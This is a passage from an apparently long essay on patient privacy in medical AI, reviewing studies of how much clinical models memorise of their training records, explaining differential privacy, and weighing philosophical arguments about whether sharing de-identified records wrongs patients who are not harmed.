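These figures are for the version of the model that predicted best. It mentioned depression somewhat more often for patients who had it, but training on their records did not change how often. The test could still have missed some memorisation, because the continuations stopped after 1,000 tokens and about a third of the patients with depression had their first diagnosis more than 1,000 tokens into their history.

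For the marker test, the researchers trained a second model with a random A or B at the end of each record. The score is the probability that, given one patient with an A and one with a B, the model assigns a higher probability to A for the patient who has it. Guessing would score 0.5. The score for training patients rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 in the best version, while the score for held-out patients stayed at about 0.5. With this many patients, the rise is far too large to be chance, so the model had retained something about its training patients that was unrelated to medicine.

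An outsider could hardly have used it, though. In the best version, the model gave a probability above 55 percent to the right marker for 30,529 training patients and to the wrong marker for 22,311. Someone who trusted these answers would have been right 58 percent of the time. The model gave a probability above 75 percent for only two patients, and it was wrong about one of them.

A low score could also mean that the test was too weak to detect memorisation. To check, Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overfitted a model on only 1,000 patients, training it until it fitted those records much better than new ones. The model recovered the training patients' markers almost perfectly but did no better than chance on held-out patients.

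The study is good evidence that a model like this doesn't reliably reveal individual patients under these tests. Better attacks might still succeed, and the average results could obscure a few patients who are badly exposed. The marker result comes from a separate model, although the two performed almost equally well on medical tasks, and retaining a random letter differs from revealing a diagnosis.

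### Another model trained on the same hospital's records

Tonekaboni and colleagues had tested a different model, EHRMamba2, on the same collection a year earlier. They removed sensitive diagnoses from patients' records and measured how well the model could predict them from what was left. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.55 to 0.62 with basic details such as age, and 0.72 to 0.75 with the first 50 codes of a record.

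This test didn't compare training patients with held-out ones. Stibbe and colleagues found that more history improves predictions for both groups, so most of the increase may be ordinary medical prediction. Tonekaboni and colleagues compared the two groups in a membership inference test on 10,000 records and found no statistically significant difference.

The researchers also changed a patient's age to see whether a sensitive prediction disappeared, which they would take as a sign of memorisation. In two examples, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the model made similar predictions for people of similar ages. A prediction that disappears when the age changes by a year or two is much stronger evidence of memorisation than one that disappears after a change of 30 years, because the risk of many illnesses depends on age.

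Patients with rare conditions could be more exposed, so the researchers also entered diagnoses that appeared only once in the training data. Two of these, dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, led to worrying predictions, but in both cases the tester had practically entered the sensitive information already.

### Language models trained on doctors' notes

Models trained on notes have retained much more. Li, Qian and colleagues trained existing language models to diagnose patients from 10,000 inpatient records at Yale New Haven Health (*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, 2025; published in *Nature Communications*, June 2026). They left identifying details in the records to measure how many the models would reproduce.

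The researchers gave one trained model the beginning of each record and had it write the rest. Across 10,000 outputs, it reproduced 3,192 identifying details that they confirmed in the original records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Many of the names may be doctors' names, since the one example given is a doctor signing a report. Some of the ages could be good guesses.

Li and colleagues then read 200 outputs that resembled the original records. They found 30 more identifying details that their software had missed, though 23 of these were only the patient's sex, which Safe Harbor allows. They also found 98 other sensitive items, including histories of drug or alcohol abuse, details about patients' families, laboratory findings, medications and hospital names. These are more worrying because they fall outside the standard definitions of identifying details and software is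 less likely to catch them.

The models began memorising records well before they were overtrained. One of them diagnosed best after seven passes through the records, and by then 7.5 percent of its outputs copied at least 30 tokens in a row from the originals. After ten passes, the figure was 11.6 percent. Stopping training when diagnosis is best reduces copying but doesn't prevent it. Copying can be harmless or useful, as with stock phrases and clinical guidelines.

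Few outsiders would have the beginning of a patient's record, as a tester does. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) examined what people with less information could learn. They trained a language model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 family-practice patients and compared its predictions for these patients with its predictions for similar patients outside the training data.

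Someone who knew only public facts about a patient, such as age, job and marital status, learned nothing more from the model if the patient was in its training data. Adding the patient's name and a list of their drugs made almost no difference. A relative could get most of the following from an appointment reminder: the patient's name, date of birth, doctor, practice and date of last visit. But given those details, the model predicted sensitive diagnoses much better for patients in its training data than for other patients. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the average gap was 0.22, and for HIV it was 0.32.

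Almost 96 percent of the notes generated from appointment details contained text copied from the patient's own records. This figure overstates the exposure because 36 percent of the copied tokens were template text, such as lists of normal findings. The researchers also chose only training patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and roughly half the patients in each test had the diagnosis being tested for, so someone checking ordinary patients for a rare condition could get more false alarms.

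### Image generators that reproduce scans

Some developers train models to generate artificial scans, hoping that researchers can share these instead of real ones. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024), Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues trained such models on four sets of images, ranging from 242 heart scans to 10,000 X-rays. They generated as many images as each training set contained and used software to look for copies. On average, 68.7 percent of the generated images were copies, and the models had copied 37.2 percent of the training images at least once.

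Two radiologists each reviewed 50 of the X-rays that the software had flagged as copies. Each rejected six, and they judged most of the others to be copies with small differences, such as a missing blood vessel. The generated images came without names, but a near-copy could still expose a patient to someone who has a named scan to compare it with.

When Dar and colleagues increased the training set from 5,000 to 20,000 X-rays, with the same number of passes through the data, the proportion copied fell from about 54 to 18 percent, but the number copied rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. Flipping and slightly rotating the images during training helped more, cutting the proportion from 32.6 to 5.6 percent in the set of 10,000.

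### Why the results differ

| Study | Training data | What the tester entered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stibbe and colleagues | Coded records of 228,508 patients | Part of a patient's history | At most 0.7 points more tokens right for training patients |
| Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) | Coded records from the same hospital | Part of a patient's history | No significant sign of membership |
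| Li and colleagues | 10,000 identifiable inpatient records | The beginning of a record | 3,192 identifying details |
| Ronaghi and colleagues | 378,035 identifiable notes | Name, date of birth and appointment details | Copied text in 96 percent of outputs |
| Dar and colleagues | 242 to 10,000 images per model | Nothing about any patient | Copies of 37 percent of training images |

Part of the explanation is the size of the model relative to the number of patients. Stibbe and colleagues' model had 49.5 million weights, or about 220 per patient. The language models that Li and colleagues trained on clinical records had about 8 billion, or 800,000 per patient. The comparison is rough because the language models' weights already held a great deal from earlier training. But Stibbe and colleagues' overfitted model shows how much memorisation can increase when a developer trains for a long time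 on few patients.

The form of the data also affects what a model retains. Coded records lose detail before training starts. Stibbe and colleagues' software replaced each measurement with one of ten ranges and removed the exact times, so many patients' records contain the same short sequences. A doctor's note, by contrast, can contain a phrase that appears in no other patient's record. Doctors also copy text from one note to the next, so the same phrase appears repeatedly in the training data. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't solve this. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a slightly altered copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one.

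Names also make it easier to find a particular patient's information in a model. Ronaghi and colleagues could enter a patient's name because the training notes contained it, which wouldn't work if names had been removed from the records. The studies also measured different things. A count of copied passages includes stock phrases, whereas a comparison of training patients with held-out patients excludes most of what a model could predict without training on a patient's records.

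The kidney model in the worked case most resembles Stibbe and colleagues' model, if the developer used coded records rather than notes. It was trained on fewer than half as many patients, which might increase memorisation, but it produces a risk score instead of a medical history, which gives an outsider much less information.

### Rating the risk on two scales

*Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a framework for comparing such risks by how much an outsider must already know about a patient and what the model then reveals. The outsider's knowledge ranges from nothing about anyone in particular to personal details such as a list of drugs. The model's disclosures range from information such as a scan, which someone could link to the patient using other data, to information that identifies her directly, such as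 her name.

Their invented examples include:

- A public image generator responds to a general request with a near-copy of a real patient's brain scan. The user needs to know nothing about her, but the scan has no name on it.
- A hospital's note-writing tool completes a sentence about a cardiology appointment with the names of another patient and a doctor. The doctor needed to know very little, and the tool has identified someone.
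- A researcher with a known patient's tissue image works out that a model's developer trained it on that image. The training data came from breast cancer patients, so this reveals her diagnosis.

The framework calls for stricter controls when an outsider needs less prior knowledge to learn about patients from the model, or can learn more about them. It also considers who can use the model. A hospital can limit and log queries to a model on its own computers, but anyone who downloads the weights can test them for as long as they like. Filters can block some revealing outputs, but they leave the information in the weights.

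The kidney model would rate low on both scales, because a user has to enter much of a patient's record to get a risk score. In variant (d), selling access to the scores would change little, while selling the weights would let buyers run their own tests. Leaving the names in, as in variant (a), affects the weights only if the developer trains on the names. In variant (b), the engineer's reading doesn't affect the weights.

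Some cases are hard to classify. In another example, a user asks for a note about a woman in her 30s with certain findings at a named hospital in a particular month. Tonekaboni and colleagues count this as needing no information about a specific patient, although she had posted clues online. That seems wrong if the user took the details from her posts. The scales also leave out how often leaks happen, so a hospital would still need test results like those above.

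### Differential privacy

Testing can find only the leaks that someone thinks to look for. Differential privacy instead limits in advance how much any one record can affect the model. Like the standard for exact unlearning, it compares the models that training could produce with and without a record. Imagine two datasets that are identical except that only one includes Ruth Keller. Training is ε-differentially private if, for every possible set of models S,

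P(training with her record gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training without it gives a model in S),

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number that the developer chooses. If ε is close to zero, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the finished model says almost nothing about whether she was in the data.

In *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, the blogger Ted explains the idea with a survey about illegal drugs. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user says yes 75 percent of the time and anyone else 25 percent of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is three, so ε, the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 1.1. A yes doesn't prove that any one person uses drugs, but a researcher can still estimate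 how many people do.

The definition also limits what an observer can conclude about Ruth Keller. *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* uses Bayes' rule to show that the observer's new odds that she was included are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. That ratio is at most e^ε, so an observer who starts with even odds ends with odds of at most e^ε to 1, or a probability of at most e^ε/(1+e^ε).

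| ε | Highest possible confidence, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 85.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

At ε = 8, the privacy guarantee alone allows an observer to become practically certain whether a patient's record was in the training data. But this is an upper limit, and real attacks may be much less successful. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) found that membership inference did about as well as guessing at ε = 4 and ε = 6.

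To train a model this way, the developer calculates how each record would change the weights, caps the size of that change and adds random noise. The usual guarantee is slightly weaker than the one above because it adds a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side of the formula. The limits in the table therefore no longer hold exactly.

A hospital should also ask whether the guarantee protects each record or each patient. If Ruth Keller has three records and ε is 1 for each, then ε is 3 for her as a patient. Someone who starts with even odds that her records were used in training could then become up to 95 percent confident. *PrivMedChat* (2026) explains that protecting all of a patient's data takes more noise or less training. Another solution is to keep only one record per patient, which cut one set of heart recordings from 475,512 to 146,332 in *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026).

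How much differential privacy reduces accuracy depends heavily on the task. *Fed-XLM-R* describes a model that sorts mental health messages by what the sender needs. The model's accuracy fell only from 92.0 percent without differential privacy to 88.3 percent at ε = 1. Dufour and Duncan's models assigned diagnostic codes to hospital discharge summaries, which is a harder task. Even at ε = 4 and ε = 6, their best method kept at most 63 percent of the performance of a model without differential privacy.

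The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* warns that the noise can reduce accuracy more for groups with few patients in the data. A kidney model trained with this noise might protect those patients' records better but miss more of their kidney injuries.

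## How someone can be wronged without being harmed

In the worked case, the developer deleted the records, nobody leaked them, and a model trained on coded records probably retains little about any one patient. If so, the patients seem no worse off because of what the hospital did. Whether the hospital still wronged them depends on what it owed them.

### Looking for a harm

Discussions of harm usually start with the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom harming someone means setting back her interests. A person has an interest in something if she stands to gain or lose by what happens to it. Mitchell, Cribb and Entwistle (2023), in *Patient Safety and the Question of Dignitary Harms*, explain that Feinberg recognises two kinds of interest. Welfare interests are basics such as health, emotional stability and freedom from severe pain. Ultimate interests are a person's larger goals and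 causes. Passing irritation or embarrassment isn't a harm, though years of it could become one by badly damaging someone's emotional stability.

Feinberg tests for a setback by comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. If the hospital had not shared its records, Ruth Keller would have had the same health, income, reputation and peace of mind. If she returns one day with failing kidneys and the model alerts her doctor, the transfer will have made her better off.

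Other tests of harm also imply that the transfer didn't harm Ruth Keller. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, considers a test that compares a person's condition with how it was before the act, and hers didn't change. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, criticises both this comparison and the comparison with how the person would have been without the act. A gunman who kills an innocent person has harmed her even if a second gunman would have killed her a moment later. Shiffrin instead looks for conditions, such as a broken leg, that people have reason to prevent or relieve. The transfer didn't put Ruth Keller in such a condition.

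Nearly all of the 100,000 people were not harmed, but there may be exceptions. Suppose one patient has campaigned for years against companies using medical records. Keeping her own record away from them could be part of a cause that matters greatly to her, and the hospital set that cause back by sharing the record, even if she never finds out.

Price and Cohen (2019), in *Privacy in the Age of Medical Big Data*, think this doesn't settle the matter. They separate worries about the consequences of losing privacy, such as a higher insurance premium, from worries that remain when there are no consequences. In their example, an organisation collects the data on your phone, including photographs of an embarrassing ailment. Its staff look through the data, decide it is worthless and destroy it. They live abroad and will never meet you or anyone you know, and you never learn that it happened. Price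 and Cohen say that many people still find this objectionable.

The example is persuasive, but it is closer to variant (b) than to the original case because somebody looks at the photographs. It also doesn't explain what the organisation did wrong. Three arguments might explain this, though some fit the worked case better than others.

### Trespass

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who picks the lock of your house while you are out and takes a nap in your bed. He brings his own sheets, damages nothing and leaves no trace, and you never find out. By any ordinary standard he hasn't harmed you, yet most people think he had no right to be there.

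In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Ripstein uses cases like this against John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others. Ripstein would replace it with a "sovereignty principle", named after Mill's own remark that each individual is sovereign over his body and mind. The napper wrongs you because he uses your house for a purpose you didn't choose, and it is up to you what your house is for. Applied to patients, the argument would run:

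1. A person has authority over certain things, including her body and her home, so other people need her permission to use them.
2. Anyone who uses them without permission wrongs her, even if she loses nothing.
3. A patient has the same kind of authority over her medical record.
4. The hospital let a company use her record without her permission.
5. So the hospital wronged her.

The third premise is the doubtful one. The hospital wrote the record and stores it, and the English judges in *Source Informatics* held that patients don't own such information. A record also plays a different part in someone's life from a house. You live in your house and decide who visits, but Ruth Keller does very little with the copy of her creatinine result on the hospital's computers, and the developer's use of it doesn't interfere with anything she does.

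It also matters why people have authority over their property. For Ripstein, it follows from the idea that "no person is in charge of another". Gardner sketches a different defence in *Ripstein on Private Authority*. We let owners decide, even though they sometimes decide foolishly, because private property leads to better use of things overall than the alternatives. Someone who accepts this defence can agree that the napper wrongs you and still ask whether a similar system for medical records would work well. If requiring permission for every use of de-identified records made research much worse, patients might not have that kind of authority over their records.

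A record might instead resemble the patient's body. Douglas (2025), in *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person’s Body?*, describes a doctor who injects you with a safe and effective vaccine without your noticing. The doctor means well and you benefit, but Douglas thinks the injection still infringes your right against interference with your body. He proposes that someone trespasses on your body if, without your consent, they touch it, or significantly alter it by a route that doesn't pass through your mind. Waving a hand near your arm so that the hairs quiver alters your body too slightly to count. A true warning about an escaped lion raises your stress hormones, but it doesn't count either, because it works through your mind.

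The hospital in the worked case meets neither condition. Nobody touched the patients to train the model, and training it didn't alter their bodies. Nurses did touch Ruth Keller to take her blood, but she agreed to that. Using a record that describes the inside of her body isn't trespassing on her body, just as noticing someone's limp isn't trespassing on their leg.

Another of Douglas's examples helps the patients more. Edith cures a sleeping guest's organ damage by drawing most of the oxygen out of his room. Douglas argues that if we think she had good reason to ask the guest first, that is evidence that she infringed a right. Many patients likewise feel that a hospital should ask them, or at least tell them, before it shares their records. Still, there can be good reasons to ask someone who has no right to refuse, such as courtesy or the chance that they know something you don't. The trespass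 argument therefore gives the patients some support, but it needs more than the comparison with houses and bodies.

### Betrayal

Patients tell doctors things they would tell almost nobody else. *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* notes that they would be less willing to do so without an assurance of secrecy. The assurance isn't only in the patient's head, since laws and professional codes require doctors, nurses and hospitals to keep confidences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Medicine* explains. This suggests another argument:

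1. A patient gives information to a hospital on the understanding that the hospital will use it for her care.
2. Someone who accepts information on an understanding owes it to the giver to keep to it.
3. Training a company's model falls outside the understanding.
4. So the hospital wronged the patient, whether or not she finds out.

This argument doesn't require her to own anything. If you tell a friend a secret, you don't own what she then knows, but she can still betray you.

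The dispute is mostly about the third premise. Price and Cohen draw on the view that the rules about where information may go depend on who receives it, how and for what purpose. They point out that people might feel differently about the same de-identified records going to a public health agency that tracks flu, a hospital planning its staffing or a drug company developing a product. The kidney developer is most like the drug company.

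The understanding between patients and the hospital seems to cover more than keeping identities secret, though the hospital could argue otherwise. Suppose you tell a friend about your divorce, and she puts the whole story into a magazine article with the names changed. No reader recognises you, but you could fairly feel betrayed. If she instead told no one and used what she had learned to give better advice to the next friend whose marriage was in trouble, hardly anyone would object. Doctors likewise use what they learn from one patient to treat another better, and patients surely expect them to.

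The kidney project resembles both examples. The developer, an outside company, learns general patterns and doesn't publish anyone's story, but it can learn them only because the hospital gave it a detailed copy of every record. So the betrayal argument is stronger against the transfer than against the learning. If the hospital had trained the same model itself, for its own wards, patients would have much less reason to feel let down.

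The Havasupai, a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, had a complaint of this kind. From 1990, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from about 200 members, who understood that it was for research on diabetes, a serious problem in the tribe. The consent form was broader and mentioned behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancestral migrations. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins in the canyon. One member found out in 2003 at a student's presentation at the university. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members a total of $700,000 and return the blood. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the later studies had wronged anyone.

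The donors knew nothing of these studies for years, but the university seems to have wronged them even before one of them walked into the lecture room. Lowry Pressly argues more generally, in an essay for The Point, that people who discover a betrayal are angry because someone betrayed them, not because they found out.

The Havasupai case also involves harm, though, because findings about inbreeding and mental illness can stigmatise a small, named tribe. In *Thought leader perspectives on benefits and harms in precision medicine research*, Beskow, Hammack and Brelsford (2018) asked 60 experts about an imaginary study of a million Americans, and harm to identifiable groups was one of the main themes. A kidney model doesn't embarrass any group or contradict anyone's beliefs about their ancestors, so the 100,000 patients share only the Havasupai donors' complaint about purpose.

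Variant (c) removes most of the doubt because the hospital has promised to ask first, so nobody needs to work out what patients tacitly understood. A promise is also binding when breaking it would not harm the other person. If you promise a friend who is moving abroad that you won't read the letters she leaves with you, you wrong her by reading them, even if they are dull and she never comes back for them.

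### Use as a means

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means to our ends. Using people is often fine. You use a taxi driver to get to the station, but the driver agreed to the trip and gets paid. The objection is to making someone serve a project that she has had no chance to accept or reject:

1. It wrongs a person to make her serve someone else's project without giving her a chance to accept or refuse.
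2. The patients' records were essential to the developer's project.
3. Nobody gave the patients that chance.
4. So the hospital and the developer wronged them.

Price and Cohen come close to this worry when they ask whether health data is a public good that can be "conscripted" for worthwhile purposes. Using data this way might serve a good cause and leave patients unharmed, but the patients, like conscripts, would not have volunteered.

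The first premise of the argument from use is too broad. When traffic engineers count cars at a junction to time the lights, the drivers' journeys serve a project that none of the drivers joined, yet nobody thinks the engineers have wronged them. To exclude this case, a defender of the argument has to say that patients had a right to withhold their records that drivers don't have over the counting of their cars. But that is what the arguments from trespass and betrayal were meant to show. The argument from use therefore can't show by itself that the patients were wronged, though it may explain why the wrong feels worse if one of the other arguments succeeds.

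It is also hard to show that the hospital treated the patients "merely" as means. It removed their names to protect them, so it gave their interests some weight. And if the patients had a duty to share their records, the hospital used them only for something they already owed. The secrecy is harder to excuse. Onora O'Neill, the philosopher who with Neil Manson described consent as a waiver, has interpreted Kant as forbidding plans that the people involved could not possibly agree to. People who don't know about a plan can't agree to it or object. On that reading, a public notice would have answered much of the complaint, even without individual consent.

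The four variants affect the arguments differently.

| Variant | Trespass | Betrayal | Use as a means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Names left in | Little changed, since permission is missing either way | Stronger, because the company can tell whose confidences it holds | Stronger, because the hospital took less care of the patients |
| (b) An engineer reads some records | Slightly stronger, as if the napper had also looked through your drawers | Stronger for those patients, because a stranger has read what they told a doctor | Little changed |
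| (c) The hospital had promised to ask | Stronger, because the hospital had accepted that the decision was the patients' | Much stronger | Stronger, because the hospital took away a choice it had offered |
| (d) The developer sells the model | Little changed | Stronger if patients would have expected only non-commercial use | Stronger, because the patients' records earn money for a company they never agreed to help |

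### Whether the acts only seem wrong because they are risky

A sceptic can explain all these reactions without accepting that harmless wrongs exist. Strangers who break into houses usually steal things or frighten people, and organisations that pass medical files around sometimes lose them. We learn to condemn such acts because they are dangerous. When a philosopher stipulates that nothing bad will happen, we still disapprove out of habit.

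The sceptic can still support laws against the harmless nap in someone else's house. Edwards points out in *Harm Principles* that philosophers have defended several harm principles, and many objections apply to only some of them. One version lets the state forbid a harmless act if forbidding it prevents harm. Police can't tell careful nappers from burglars, so a ban on entering other people's houses without permission might cover both.

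That explains why there should be a rule, but not why you in particular could demand an apology from the napper. We also seem to react more to a lack of permission than to risk. A clumsy friend you invite to stay is far more likely to break something than Ripstein's fastidious stranger, but only the stranger wrongs you. The sceptic could answer that, in ordinary life, permission is a good sign that someone is safe. That may be so, but it implies that a homeowner who has watched a video of the whole harmless nap has nothing left to complain about.

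*Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) argues that the harm principle and the sovereignty principle complement each other and that neither takes priority. A single act can violate both, as when a burglar breaks a window and terrifies the owner.

The sceptic's view also doesn't fully clear the hospital, because it couldn't know when it sent the records that everything would turn out well. *What ethical approaches are used by scientists when sharing health data?* reports that some interviewed scientists thought the risk of misuse was so low that they could ignore it. The study rejects this, citing Lundgren and Stefánsson's argument that there is no probability below which a rational person may treat a risk as different in kind. A very small risk may well be worth taking, but someone still has to weigh it. If the hospital never did, patients have a complaint about the risk even if all wrongs ultimately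 depend on harm.

### Whether lost control or indignity is itself a harm

Other critics agree that something bad happened to the patients but say it was a harm. They think Feinberg's comparison misses the harm only because it leaves control or dignity off the list of interests.

Calo (2011), in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, ties harm to loss of control over information, but within limits. A subjective privacy harm is the unpleasant sense that someone is watching you. An objective one is the unexpected or forced use of your information against you. Calo considers a case almost identical to variant (b), in which an employee looks at a record, forms no judgement and tells nobody. Calo accepts that this can be a violation of privacy but denies that there is any privacy harm unless the person whose record it is finds out or someone uses the information against her. The account therefore supports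 the idea that someone can lose control of her information without being harmed.

Calo also suggests why people find this hard to accept. When we imagine a hidden Peeping Tom, we know about him and his victim doesn't, so we may attribute our own discomfort to her. That is a good reason to be careful with such examples, but it casts more doubt on the claim that she is harmed than on the claim that he wrongs her, which Calo doesn't dispute.

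The account has the awkward implication that if the hospital wrote to its patients after day 90, the letter would cause the only privacy harm in the case, because some patients would feel watched or used. Calo accepts a similar result for notices about data breaches. This is not a good reason for the hospital to keep quiet. Patients would be upset mainly because the hospital had left them out, which it could have avoided by telling them beforehand.

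Pressly goes further than Calo and thinks an undetected snooper does harm you. Pressly's reason is that who you are depends partly on how other people see you, and once a hacker has read your searches, you can no longer be anyone else to that hacker. This argument applies only if someone has learned something about you. In the original case, no person at the developer learned anything about Ruth Keller. Whether software that processes her record counts as having access to it is a separate question.

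Another approach is to treat such wrongs as dignitary harms, which are injuries to someone's standing as a person that can occur without her noticing. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of staff carelessly leaving the curtains open while they wash a comatose patient. They suggest that dignity could count as one of Feinberg's welfare interests, in which case an affront to it might set that interest back. They also report an objection by the philosopher Robert Simpson, who distinguishes treating someone as inferior from actually making her inferior. For example, a consultant who is rude to someone treats her as inferior without lowering her real status.

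The hospital in the worked case made a decision about its patients without involving them, as hospitals do when they change menus or visiting hours. It didn't single anyone out or demean them. To show that the decision was an affront, you would have to show that it was partly the patients' to make.

The same problem arises for lost control. American patients had no legal power to stop the transfer of de-identified records, so the hospital took no such power from them. They lost control only in the sense that the hospital ignored a moral claim to it. Anyone who calls the loss a harm must therefore still show that patients had that claim. If they did, it makes little moral difference whether we call the result a harm or a wrong, though the label can matter a great deal in court.

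### Whether the benefits outweigh the wrong

Another opponent grants that the hospital wronged its patients but thinks the wrong was trivial next to the lives the model might save. Price and Cohen allow that a violation of privacy may be justified, all things considered, if the benefits are fairly distributed, and that it is easier to justify when the people who supplied the data are among those who benefit. The kidney project meets this standard quite well, since some of the 100,000 will come back to the hospital as patients.

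Douglas allows the same answer by distinguishing between infringing a right and violating it. The doctor with the vaccine infringes your right. If there was a good enough reason, such as an epidemic, the doctor acted permissibly and so didn't violate it. But the right doesn't disappear when something outweighs it. In *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, shooting an innocent bystander in the leg to save a million lives still infringes her right not to be shot.

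In Feinberg's example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker did nothing blameworthy, but still owes the owner an explanation and the price of the furniture. Similarly, if the kidney model justified using the records without consent, the hospital could still owe its patients an account of what it did.

The benefits also excuse only what was needed to get them. The hiker may burn the chairs but not take the silver. Saving lives could perhaps justify not asking for consent, but it doesn't justify failing to publish a notice, because the model would have saved about as many people with one. In variant (c) the hospital would also have to explain why it made a promise that it would need to break.

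### Whether 100,000 small wrongs add up

Price and Cohen observe that big data tends to increase the number of people a privacy violation affects. If the hospital slightly wronged each of 100,000 patients, the total wrong might be serious.

Suppose the model saves 20 to 40 lives among the next 100,000 inpatients, as in the earlier estimate. That is one life for every 2,500 to 5,000 patients whose records the hospital used without telling them. Even someone who thinks wrongs add up might find that acceptable, provided the model works that well and there was no better way to build it.

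T. M. Scanlon gives a reason to doubt that patients' complaints add up. In his example, a technician is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him at once would mean interrupting a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should free him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his. By the same reasoning, no patient could say that the secret use of her record was as bad for her as dying of kidney failure would be for someone else. If the only options were to use the records secretly or let that person die, the number of patients wouldn't matter.

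But they weren't the only options, and the number of patients affects how much effort the hospital should have made to inform them. Suppose it owes each patient a dollar's worth of effort. With 100,000 patients, it should be ready to spend $100,000, which might pay for a letter to each of them. Having too many patients to tell is no excuse, because the total it owes grows at the same rate as the cost of the letters. A notice on its website costs about the same for a hundred patients as for 100,000, so the excuse for not publishing one gets weaker as a project involves more people.

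Many small acts can also combine to cause a different kind of harm. Calo imagines a police force that watches people without cause, hands out undeserved fines and sometimes uses violence. Each act does damage, and together they also destroy the neighbourhood's trust. Trust may survive if one hospital secretly shares records, because nobody knows. But if hundreds do so and the practice comes out, patients everywhere may start to withhold information from their doctors, including patients whose records no developer ever used.

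## Whether training on a record counts as access to it

In the original case, the developer's software processed all 100,000 records, but no one there read any of them. Some philosophers would conclude that the patients lost no privacy, so any complaint must be about something else. Others would say they lost it when the files arrived, because from then on someone at the company could have looked.

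### The diary and the voyeur

Mainz (2021), in *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy*, defines the access and control views of privacy. On the access view, you have privacy about a fact with respect to another person as long as that person doesn't actually access the fact. On the control view, you have that privacy as long as you control whether the person knows the fact.

The difference became important in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting phone and internet records in bulk. Analysts never looked at most of them. In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, Macnish (2018) suggests that critics saw a vast invasion of privacy because they assumed the control view, while the agencies saw none because they assumed the access view.

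Macnish defends the access view with a story about a diary. You leave it in a café, come back half an hour later and see it on a stranger's table. She explains that she picked it up to keep it safe and didn't open it. You had no control over the diary while you were away, but Macnish thinks you lost no privacy. In another version, the stranger hasn't read the diary but pretends she has, and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. You still haven't lost any privacy, though you are worse off than if she had read it out of curiosity and told no one.

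Boonin (2017) discusses Gerald Foos, a motel owner near Denver who reportedly spied on guests for decades and called this "harmless" because they didn't know. Doyle (2009), in *Privacy and perfect voyeurism*, argues that secret watching isn't wrong if nobody ever discovers or publicises it. Doyle admits that the opposite intuition is hard to shake, and would severely punish voyeurs who were caught.

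A voyeur's victim can lose privacy without finding out, but this doesn't support the control view over the access view, because the voyeur does look. Control theorists need a case in which nobody looks. In *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, Munch describes someone who secretly installs a camera in a man's house and never watches the footage. Munch thinks this violates the man's right to privacy, although nobody has learned anything about him.

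The control view also has trouble with an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Your neighbour invents an X-ray device that lets him see through walls, so you no longer control who sees you at home. Thomson thinks he violates your right to privacy only when he points the device at your house.

Mainz answers by distinguishing Republican Control from Negative Control. You have Republican Control only if the other person couldn't get the information even by trying, so the neighbour's invention takes it away. You still have Negative Control, because you keep it as long as nobody actually gets the information. A control theorist can escape Thomson's objection by choosing Negative Control, but the control view then has the same implications as the access view.

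### Software and the engineer

For the control view, this table uses Republican Control, since Negative Control would add nothing to the access view.

| Case | Access view | Control view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The stranger keeps the diary shut | No loss of privacy | Loss |
| The voyeur watches undetected | Loss | Loss |
| Nobody watches the camera footage | No loss | Loss |
| Only software processes the patients' records | No loss, unless software counts as a reader | Loss, if the developer could identify the patients |
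| Variant (b): an engineer reads some records | Loss, if the engineer learns something about a particular patient | No further loss |

The answers differ because, on the access view, patients lose privacy when someone learns something about them, while on the control view they lose it as soon as someone could. So on the control view, an engineer who has been able to open any record since the files arrived takes no further control from patients by opening one. This is awkward for control theorists, because many patients would surely mind someone reading their record more than someone being able to. The hospital's own computer staff had also been able to open Ruth Keller's record for years. If being able to look is enough, she lost privacy to all of them long before the developer was involved.

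Removing the names complicates the control view further. Anyone at the developer can read that a woman born in 1961 had a creatinine of 1.9, but to learn this about Ruth Keller they would have to work out that the record is hers. Unless the developer has other data to match against the file, she may have kept control even though it holds a copy of her record.

Whether software counts as a reader matters more for the access view. In an article summarised in PogoWasRight's *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, the legal scholar Matthew Tokson argues that the law should not recognise a loss of privacy when only automated systems process people's information. Tokson also finds that internet users distinguish sharply between disclosure to machines and to humans.

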